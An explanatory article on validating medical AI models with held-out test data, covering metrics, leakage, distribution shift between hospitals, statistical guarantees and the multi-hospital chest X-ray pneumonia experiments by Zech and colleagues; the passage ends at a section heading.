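# Validating medical AI on held-out test data: what the score shows about real-world performance

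## How medical AI models are tested before use

A medical AI model is a program that takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or blood test results, and estimates the chance that the patient has a certain disease or will develop it later. Developers build these models by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the model until its estimates match the known answers for a large number of past cases. They usually test the finished model on other past cases, which they set aside at the start and used for nothing else. These cases are called the held-out test set, and the score on them is normally the main result in the paper that introduces the model.

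Cases from one archive tend to resemble the rest of that archive, but they may not resemble the patients at a different hospital next year. A model's score on held-out cases from the archive may therefore not show how well it would perform at that hospital.

### One model, from archive to ward

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a chest X-ray classifier step by step. The Stanford University team first collected 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres, dating from October 2002 to July 2017, along with the radiologists' original reports.

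Every training image needs a label for whether the X-ray shows a given finding. Relabelling 224,316 images by hand would have taken radiologists an enormous amount of time, so the team wrote software that searches each X-ray's report for 14 observations, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The software marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain. If a report reads "cannot exclude pneumothorax", the software marks collapsed lung as uncertain.

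The team then trained a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. They passed the whole training set through it three times, in batches of 16 images. For each image, the network returned a probability for every observation. The training procedure compared these probabilities with the labels and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

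The main choice that training left open was how to handle the "uncertain" labels. The team tried five approaches: ignoring them, counting them all as positive, counting them all as negative, treating "uncertain" as a third answer, and having an earlier version of the model fill them in. They compared the resulting models on 200 more X-ray studies (a study is one examination, sometimes with more than one view) from 200 patients, which three radiologists had labelled by eye. For each finding, they kept the approach that did best. This step is called tuning, and the 200 studies are the tuning set.

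The team tested the model last, on 500 studies from 500 patients, none of whom were in the tuning set. Five radiologists labelled each image, and the team used their majority vote as the correct answer. Three other radiologists read the same images so the team could compare the model's performance with theirs.

A test score measures agreement with one particular set of reference labels, so it matters who provided them. The training labels came from reports, and a radiologist writing a report usually knows something of the patient's history. The test labels came from radiologists who had only the image. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* that the two kinds of label carry different clinical information.

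Suppose a hospital installs the model. Developers typically freeze it first, so the same image always gets the same output. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, calls this a locked model. A patient has an X-ray, and the model returns 0.72 for fluid around the lungs. The hospital has set the alert at 0.5, so the image moves to the top of the radiologist's list. Nobody has five expert opinions on this image. A doctor makes a decision, and whether the patient had fluid may become clear the next day or never. The patient may also be older or sicker than the typical Stanford patient, and the X-ray machine may be a different make.

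### Why developers hold cases out

Models need a separate test set because a large network can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures, and trained ordinary networks on the result. One network still matched 100% of the training labels, but it scored only 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing yields with ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also scored 100% in training, but it scored between 86% and 89% on new pictures, depending on the settings.

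A model's confidence also doesn't show whether its predictions are correct. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks on the same random labels, from different random starting points. The networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures but conflicted on new ones, and the networks became more confident even as their predictions conflicted.

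A milder, more common form of this problem is overfitting, in which the model learns quirks of individual training patients along with the general signs of disease. Testing on held-out cases exposes overfitting if those cases are truly separate from the training data. The same patient must not appear in both the training and test sets because that inflates the score, according to *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians*, an introductory guide for doctors. Stanford's archive holds more than three images per patient on average, so splitting it by image would put many patients in both sets.

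The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries thirty versions of a model on it and reports the best, part of that version's lead is luck, and the test set has in effect become a second tuning set. *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists, therefore advises using the test set only once, at the very end. A related trick is to redo the random split until the result looks good. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to P hacking, which means rerunning an analysis until it gives a publishable result.

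Collins and colleagues advise against a single random split in most cases. With a few hundred or a few thousand patients, a split leaves too few to train a stable model and too few to measure its performance. They prefer methods that use every patient for both training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into groups, usually five or ten, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until each group has been the test set, then average the scores. In bootstrapping, they draw a random sample of patients from the data, allowing repeats, build a model on that sample, and record how much better it does there than on the original data. After several hundred rounds, the average gap estimates how much the training score overstates performance, and they subtract it from that score. Deep networks often take too much computing to train hundreds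 of times, so Collins and colleagues accept a split for them, as long as both parts are very large.

### What the scores measure

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray, and 100 of them have fluid around the lungs. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert if the score is above a cut-off called the threshold.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
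| Fluid present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fluid | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Doctors care about both because accuracy alone misleads when a disease is rare. This model classifies 810 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 900 correctly but miss every sick patient.

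The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Here that is 90 of 270, or 33%, so two alerts in three are false. For the radiologist who has to respond to them, this may be the most important figure of all, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

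In the CheXpert training data, about 40% of studies were labeled positive for fluid around the lungs. Using 40% as the prevalence in the formula, with the same model, threshold, sensitivity and specificity, raises the PPV from 33% to 75% because the patients are different.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose the hospital raises it and the model then flags 70 of the 100 sick patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. Sensitivity falls to 70%, specificity rises to 95%, and the PPV rises to 61%. The model now misses 30 patients with fluid on the lungs instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does, which these metrics don't measure.

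Researchers often use a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, usually the AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. In the example, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient has the higher score in 82,800 of them, the AUC is 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

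Fytas and colleagues note that the AUC does not change with prevalence as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among sick patients and among healthy ones. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it also means that the AUC does not measure how many alerts will be false. These distributions can differ between patient groups. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that when patients are more alike, their estimated risks bunch together and the AUC tends to drop. Case mix, meaning the make-up of a patient group by age, severity, other illnesses and reason for testing, can therefore change the AUC even when the model stays the same.

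Calibration is agreement between the predicted risks and the rates that actually occur. In an example from the FDA's glossary, if a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk, for example, changes the calibration but not the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. Calibration matters whenever doctors act on the predicted risk itself. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if a clinic offers a biopsy to men whose risk of serious prostate cancer is 10% or more, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

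### Four kinds of validation

Machine-learning researchers use the word "validation" for tuning a model, while in medicine it means checking a finished product. Irvin and colleagues followed the machine-learning usage when they called their 200 tuning studies the validation set. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace the confusion through the literature. One of their examples is a well-known 2016 paper on detecting diabetic eye disease, which used "validation set" for what engineers would call the test set. A team that later reproduced the work had to switch the names back. From here on, validation means measuring a finished model.

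Internal validation tests the model on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, such as the 500 Stanford test patients. Cross-validation and bootstrapping are also forms of internal validation. The result shows whether the model overfitted.

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same source. For the Stanford model, that could mean everyone who had a chest X-ray in 2018. Van Calster and colleagues count this as a form of external validation, while *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) places it between internal and external. Keeping it separate makes sense because later patients receive new treatments and are perhaps imaged on a new scanner, but they live in the same area and see doctors in the same building.

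External validation tests the unchanged model on data from a source that supplied no training data. For example, a 2026 study, *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, used 485 CT scans from 13 institutions to train a model to find tumours in the front of the chest, and 62 further scans to tune it. The study then tested the model on 164 scans from 121 institutions that had contributed no training or tuning data. Statisticians disagree about how much a single external test is worth.

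Local validation tests a model on data from the hospital that will use the model. The test is also external if the hospital supplied no training data, and it would also be temporal if Stanford tested its own model on recent patients. An external test is local only for the hospital where it took place. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, recommend that each healthcare provider build its own test set from a representative sample of its patients, without adding extra sick cases, and keep it away from anyone training a model. When a hospital repeats the test over time, the validation is called recurring.

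### Two different questions

A held-out score estimates how well a model will do on more data like the test data. Statistical theory supports that estimate as long as the new data really are similar. Hospital managers want to know how well the model will do at their own hospital from now on, where the data may be different.

In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that predicts infection after knee replacement. Its developers train it on records from one private hospital, where most patients are young and healthy, and it performs very well in testing. A public hospital then adopts it, but many patients there have other serious illnesses. The model may now recommend antibiotics for the wrong people, even though the original test was done correctly. The difference between the test data and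 the data in use is called a distribution shift, and the patients, equipment and practices involved in the model's actual use are its deployment population. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting prediction models, that test data should represent the people for whom the model is meant. A random sample of the developers' own records meets that standard only if the records as a whole represent those people.

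Even a perfect local test cannot guarantee how well a model will perform in the future, because every test set consists of past patients. Hospitals replace scanners, treatments improve, and the model itself may change what doctors do.

Researchers study the gap between held-out scores and real-world performance in several ways. They can prove mathematically under what conditions a score carries over to new patients, but the proof does not show whether a particular hospital meets those conditions. Using archived X-rays and tissue slides from several institutions, they can keep the model fixed, change only where the images come from, and look for the reason when a score drops. Reviews of published studies give an idea of how often scores drop and by how much, though Collins and colleagues, in their guide to evaluating prediction models, suspect that mostly favourable external tests are published.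 Observing tools already used in hospitals can reveal things that archives do not record, such as staff ignoring alerts, but it is often hard to tell what would have happened without the tool. Prospective trials follow patients forward in time, and the strongest randomly assign which patients receive care with the model's help. These trials are slow and expensive, but they are the best way to learn whether patients end up better off, which, as Kelly and colleagues stress, higher accuracy does not guarantee.

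## What statistical theory guarantees about a held-out score

Testing a model on held-out patients is much like opinion polling. A pollster questions a random sample of voters to estimate what all voters think, and a developer runs the model on a sample of patients to estimate how often it would be wrong across everyone the sample represents. Both estimates apply only to the population the sample came from.

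### The guarantee and its conditions

Let P be the distribution that the test cases come from. For the Stanford X-ray model, P describes the patients who had chest X-rays there between 2002 and 2017, with their images and diagnoses. The model is a fixed rule f, which turns an image x into a prediction f(x). A loss L(y, f(x)) measures how bad the prediction is when the correct answer is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

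Developers want to know the expected loss:

R_P(f) = E_P[L(y, f(x))]

With the simple loss, this is the share of all patients in P that the model would get wrong. Nobody has every patient in P, so developers average the loss over their n test cases instead:

estimate = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

If every test case is a random draw from P and none was used to build the model, then each loss in the sum has an expected value of R_P(f), and so does their average. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of R_P(f), which means that a single test set may give a score that is too high or too low, but the errors average out over many test sets. Sensitivity works the same way with only the sick patients, and the AUC is a similar average over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

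A training score fails the second condition because the predictor was fitted to the same data. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that a held-out estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the held-out data.

The guarantee doesn't require the training data to come from P. If a hospital in Leeds tests the Stanford model on a random sample of its own patients, it gets an unbiased estimate of the model's performance at that hospital, even though the model was trained on Californian patients. Likewise, a test at Stanford gives an unbiased estimate of performance at Stanford. In the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) therefore advise researchers to decide, before they split the data, what will be new when the model is in use (a new image, a new patient or a new hospital).

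### Confidence intervals

An unbiased estimate can still be far off if the test set is small. Suppose a model finds 180 of 200 sick patients, for a sensitivity of 0.90. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would typically vary from one test set to another, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives about 0.86 to 0.94. If the developers repeated the test on many fresh sets of 200 sick patients from P and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

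The interval is calculated only from the sensitivity and the number of patients. It accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which patients from P ended up in the test set. It would be the same if the hospital planned to use the model on children, or with a scanner that produced none of the test images.

The interval for sensitivity depends on the number of sick patients, who can be hard to find. If 10% of patients have the disease, a random sample needs about 2,000 patients to include 200 sick ones. At a prevalence of 1.2%, it needs nearly 17,000.

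The simple formula is also unreliable in small samples. If a model detects 18 of 20 sick patients, the formula gives an interval for sensitivity of 0.77 to 1.03, though sensitivity cannot exceed 1. The Wilson interval gives 0.70 to 0.97. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared several methods using the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks. They fitted a distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. The simple formula did poorly. The Wilson interval did best for accuracy, but its advantage over resampling methods only mattered with fewer than about 25 cases.

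Researchers have found that a classification model typically needs about 250 test cases for a confidence interval 0.1 wide. For the AUC, the typical interval was still wider than 0.05 at 1,000 cases. Two models whose AUCs differ by 0.01 on a few hundred patients may therefore be equally good. Readers often can't check this, because more than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a conference on medical image computing, reported no measure of uncertainty, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). Of the classification papers that did report one, only 12% gave a confidence interval.

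The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If a test set contains several images of each patient, the images partly repeat each other, and the interval comes out too narrow. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate correction:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of images or recordings, m is the average number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between those from the same patient. In the paper's example, 30 people each contribute 20 short segments of a brain-wave recording, and ρ is 0.6. The 600 segments provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

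### How the guarantee fails without any shift

Leakage occurs whenever model development uses information that wouldn't be available for a real prediction. It breaks the second condition, so the score can be too high even if the deployment population is identical to P.

One route is the overlap mentioned earlier, in which a patient has images in both the training and test sets. The network may learn to associate the shape of a patient's ribs, or the position of a pacemaker, with that patient's diagnosis, and then get the test image right by recognising the patient. The score then estimates performance on people whose diagnoses were in the training data, which is much easier than diagnosing new patients. Some models are meant for patients they have already learned from, as when a device adapts to its owner. Baygin and colleagues accept a split by recording in that case, but not for a model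 meant to diagnose new people. A later section describes this kind of leakage in tissue-slide benchmarks.

Preprocessing can also leak information about the test cases. Before training, researchers often rescale the data, fill in missing values or discard features that seem unrelated to the disease. If they do this before splitting the dataset, the test cases influence the model.

The effect can be large. If 60 patients have random diagnoses and 10,000 measurements of pure noise each, some measurements will match the diagnoses by chance. If a researcher picks those measurements using all 60 patients and then runs cross-validation, the held-out patients' diagnoses have already influenced the selection, so the match carries over to them. Baygin and colleagues built an example of this kind in which accuracy was 93.3%. It fell to 51.7%, about what guessing yields, when they redid the selection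 inside each training fold.

Rescaling usually does less damage because it doesn't involve the diagnoses. One suggested check, which works for most kinds of leakage, is to shuffle the diagnoses at random and rerun the entire analysis, including the preprocessing. If the model still beats chance, something is leaking.

The third route is choosing among models by their scores on one test set, as in the earlier case of a team that reports the best of thirty versions. If each version is right 80% of the time and the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best score on a 500-case test set will average nearly 84%.

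If a team fixes its list of models in advance, a standard worst-case bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 test cases are enough to be 95% sure that one model's measured accuracy is within five percentage points of its true accuracy. For 1,000 models at once, about 2,120 cases are enough, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Teams usually look at a score, change the model and test again rather than test a fixed list of models, so each new model depends on the test cases through the earlier scores. Dwork and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of test cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of models. They propose a program that controls the team's access to the test set. When a model does about as well on the test set as on the training set, the program confirms only that there is no overfitting. Otherwise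 it returns an estimate of the model's true score. This limits how much the team can learn about individual test cases, so the team can reuse the set many more times.

The worst case seems to be rare in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a dataset. Competitors repeatedly checked their models against one held-out set, and a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the results on the two sets revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that rival models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that one will outscore the others by chance. This is somewhat reassuring for medical AI, but many medical test sets contain only a few hundred patients or fewer, and chance affects scores more in small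 sets.

### When the hospital's patients differ from the test patients

Let Q be the distribution of cases the model is used on in practice. The held-out score is still an unbiased estimate of the loss under P, but the hospital needs to know the loss under Q. Without assumptions about how Q differs from P, the score places no limit on that loss. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that if the two distributions can differ in any way at all, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor.

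Probability theory offers two ways to break down the distribution of images and diagnoses:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In the first version, p(x) describes which kinds of patients and images occur, and p(y | x) is the chance of disease given the image. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence, and p(x | y) describes what sick and healthy patients look like. The AUC depends on p(x | y) because it compares the scores of sick and healthy patients, while calibration depends on p(y | x). A change can therefore affect one without affecting the other.

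| What changes | What stays the same | AUC | Calibration | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The risk for each type of patient | Usually changes | Stays good if it was good for every type | Can change |
| Prevalence | How sick and healthy patients look | Stays the same | Breaks | Changes |
| Image acquisition | The patients and their diagnoses | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Meaning or recording of the label | The patients and their images | Can change | Can change | Can change |

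A model's AUC can fall at a new site because the mix of patients is different, even if its risk estimates are still correct. Suppose a hypothetical model predicts heart attacks, correctly giving low-risk patients a 5% risk and high-risk patients a 40% risk. Its AUC is 0.75 in a general practice where half the patients are high-risk, but only 0.57 in a specialist clinic where 90% are, because the clinic's patients are more alike. The model is perfectly calibrated in both places, and if high-risk results count as positive, its PPV is 40% in both.

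As Fytas and colleagues noted, a change in prevalence alone does not change the AUC. It does make the predicted risks wrong, because a suspicious shadow is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct each risk by converting it to odds, multiplying by the new prevalence odds divided by the old ones, and converting the result back to a risk. For example, if a calibrated model gives a patient a risk of 0.72 where the prevalence is 34.2%, the same image means a risk of about 0.06 where the prevalence is 1.2%.

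An alert threshold tuned at one prevalence may be wrong at another. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) calls for recalibration whenever prevalence changes and warns that accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most common measures in medical imaging papers, depend on prevalence.

A new scanner can produce a different image of the same body. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on scans from a 3-tesla research MRI machine and then used with weaker 1.5-tesla hospital machines. The effect on the test score depends on how the network responds. If the new scanner raised every patient's risk score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be too high and the model would raise more false alarms. If it blurred small tumours, the AUC would fall as well. We can't tell from theory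 which will happen, so somebody has to measure the effect.

Two hospitals may label the same image differently because they use different grading scales, or because one relies on trainees and the other on senior radiologists. The model's score then differs between the hospitals even though its output is the same. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than reconciling the labels or relabelling some of the data. A hospital should settle what its labels mean before blaming the model for a poor local score.

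van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the results for the first two rows of the table and argues that the direction of cause and effect indicates which row is more likely to apply. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes what the model measures. Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, and moving to a hospital with more pneumonia needn't change the shadow. In prognosis, the measurements usually come before the outcome. Age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack, and moving to a clinic with older patients needn't change the risk at a given age and cholesterol level. Diagnostic models should therefore tend to keep their AUC and lose their calibration at a new site, while prognostic models should do the reverse.

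van Amsterdam tested half of this prediction on published models for heart and circulatory disease, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The change in AUC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and there were no data on calibration.

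Hospitals also usually differ in more than one way. Reviews of diagnostic tests show that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which wouldn't happen if only prevalence changed. A likely reason is that a specialist hospital sees more cases and also more advanced ones, which are easier to detect.

### Two worked examples

A model's PPV can differ between hospitals by even more than in the earlier example, where it went from 33% to 75%. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and 34.2% of a hospital's patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 342 sick ones. The model flags 308 of them, along with 66 of the 658 healthy patients, so its PPV is 82%. In a hospital where the prevalence is 1.2%, 1,000 patients include only 12 sick ones. The model flags 11 of them and 99 healthy patients, so its PPV is 10% and nine in ten alerts are false. The held-out sensitivity,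 specificity and AUC are correct in both hospitals, but a doctor can generally believe an alert only in the first.

Within a single population, the AUC does not depend on prevalence, but this does not hold when researchers pool patients from hospitals with different prevalences. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 patients from hospital A, where 50% are sick, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% are sick. A useless model scores everyone from A as 1 and everyone from B as 0.

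There are 550 sick patients and 1,450 healthy ones, which makes 797,500 pairs. In 475,000 of them, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 297,500, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score, and a tie counts as half. In the other 25,000, the model ranks them the wrong way round. The pooled AUC is

(475,000 + 148,750) / 797,500 ≈ 0.78

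Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The hospital's identity is a shortcut, meaning a clue that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease.

A random split wouldn't reveal the problem, since the training and test sets would contain the same mixture of hospitals. There is no leakage, and 0.78 is an unbiased estimate for new patients drawn from that mixture, but no doctor treats patients from the whole mixture. The next section describes a real case in which hospital identity alone could predict pneumonia in this way. Baygin and colleagues conclude that a random split of data from several centres can't support a claim about a new centre. To support that claim, researchers have to hold out whole centres.

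### Correcting the score by reweighting

If the researchers know how the hospital's patients differ from the test patients, they can sometimes correct the score without new diagnoses. They count each test case more or less heavily, according to how common that kind of case is at the hospital:

R_Q(f) = E_P[(q(x) / p(x)) × L(y, f(x))]

Here p(x) is how common cases like x are in the test population, and q(x) is how common they are at the hospital. Pollsters do the same when they give extra weight to each young person in a sample that has too few of them.

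For example, suppose 80% of the test patients are under 65 and 20% are older, and the model is wrong for 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones, so its overall error is 7%. At the hospital, 40% of patients are under 65 and 60% are older. Weighting the younger test patients by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and the older ones by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 gives a corrected error of 11%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a minority of the cases now carries most of the weight. By a common approximation, 1,000 test cases with these weights give about as precise an estimate as 500 unweighted ones.

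One assumption behind reweighting is covariate shift, which means that p(y | x) is the same in the test data and at the hospital where the model will be used, so patients with the same measurements have the same chance of disease. Weighting by age alone requires the stronger assumption that the model makes mistakes at the same rate on, for example, 70-year-olds in both places, although one hospital's 70-year-olds may be much sicker. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, stress that covariate shift can't be verified statistically. Checking it would require confirmed diagnoses from the hospital where the model will be used, and with enough of those, the error could be measured directly.

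The other assumption, overlap, is that every kind of patient at the hospital also occurs in the test population. If the test set contains no children, p(x) is zero for them, the weight is undefined, and reweighting cannot show how the model performs on them. If children make up 10% of the hospital's patients and the error among the adults is 11%, the overall error could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. Castro and colleagues also warn that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that are missing from the data.

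Images make this harder. A hospital can look up the age distribution of its patients, but nobody can write down how common a particular X-ray is. Researchers can instead estimate the weights by training a second model to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If the scanners leave different traces, that model may succeed every time, which means the two sets of images don't overlap.

When only the prevalence has changed, the weights are q(y) / p(y) instead. A hospital can easily calculate these if it knows its prevalence, but they are valid only if the disease looks the same in both places.

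### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took another approach, which does not assume covariate shift. They asked how bad a model's error could be in a new place, given its error in the old one. For any model h in a family of models H, they proved that

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term is the error on the original population, which a held-out score estimates. The distance d(P, Q) measures how much the two populations differ, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Any two models disagree on some fraction of patients from P and some fraction of patients from Q, and d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of models in H. The term λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single model in H could achieve.

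The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model with that smallest total error.

1. On Q, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. The rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than the rate on P, by the definition of d.
3. On P, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors on P.

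Adding these gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. If the error on P is 8%, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, the error at the new hospital is at most 23%.

A hospital can estimate the distance from images alone, without any diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be estimated by training a model to tell the two sets of images apart. The worse that model does, the closer the two populations are.

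The hospital can't estimate λ in the same way, because that requires diagnoses from its own patients. If the two hospitals define pneumonia differently, no model can do well at both and λ is large, but the hospital couldn't tell this from unlabelled images. The bound is also a worst case over the whole family of models, so a high bound is not a sign that the model the hospital wants to use will fail. For example, if one archive prints a small logo in the corner of every X-ray, a neural network can separate the archives perfectly. The distance is then at its maximum and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the logo has no effect on the hospital's chosen model.

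Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds of this type for neural networks, including on a chest X-ray task. They built one population from the Stanford data plus 20% of another large archive, and used the rest of that archive as the new population, which guaranteed that the two overlapped. In their main experiments, they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained networks to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. In their standard form, all four bounds were above 100% error and therefore useless.

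Some of the bounds became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point for the calculation. Of the bounds that needed no diagnoses from the new population, the best used the weights q(x) / p(x). But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had arranged the overlap themselves and assumed that the weights were exactly right. The guarantee also applied to the average of a random collection of networks, not to the single network a hospital would install.

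A hospital that can confirm the diagnoses in a random sample of its own patients does not need the weights or λ. If the sample includes 200 sick patients, the hospital can measure the model's sensitivity to within about four percentage points, whatever data the developers used.

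## Experiments with chest X-rays from several hospitals

The prevalences in the PPV example above, 34.2% and 1.2%, come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first study of whether neural networks for reading X-rays work on data from hospitals not used in training. Like most of the studies below, it compares a model's internal and external scores.

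### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

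The hospitals had very different patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

The team divided the Mount Sinai and NIH patients into training, tuning and test groups, with no patient in more than one group. They then trained a common type of image network, DenseNet-121, on Mount Sinai's training images, on the NIH's, and on both together. For pneumonia, the Indiana images served only as an external test. These were the AUCs:

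| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with data from both hospitals would normally report the 0.931, the model's held-out score on data from the hospitals it was trained on. But the same model scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The pooled score was higher because it also compared patients across the two hospitals, as in the pooled example in the previous section. To see how high a score the hospital alone could produce, the team ranked every patient by the average prevalence at their hospital, ignoring the X-rays. This scored 0.861, higher than any of the networks scored within a single hospital.

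Pooling the data may well have produced a better model, even though the joint model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 at Indiana. It did about as well at Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and it did better at Indiana than either of the models trained on one hospital. The score on the pooled test set was a badly inflated measure of how good the model was.

The inflation is even clearer at a fixed sensitivity. The team set the threshold on each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. The joint model correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia on the pooled data, but only 23% at Indiana. It flagged 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases there, along with about 2,900 X-rays without pneumonia.

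### Changing only the prevalence

The hospitals also differed in their patients' age and severity of illness, their equipment and their labelling, so these scores don't prove that the difference in prevalence misled the network. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts. Each contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of all its patients had pneumonia, with the same rate in men and women. The team varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. They trained the same type of network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from that cohort and on the Indiana X-rays.

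| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same prevalence, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external scores were almost equal. As the gap in prevalence widened, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the cause can't be something peculiar to Mount Sinai's cases.

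This experiment is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of hospitals because the researchers set the prevalence gap themselves. The hospitals, their labelling methods and the size of the cohort stayed the same, so none of them can explain the trend. But the fall at Indiana is less well established than the rise in the internal scores, because the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score in the most skewed cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one in the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819).

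### How a network can recognise a hospital

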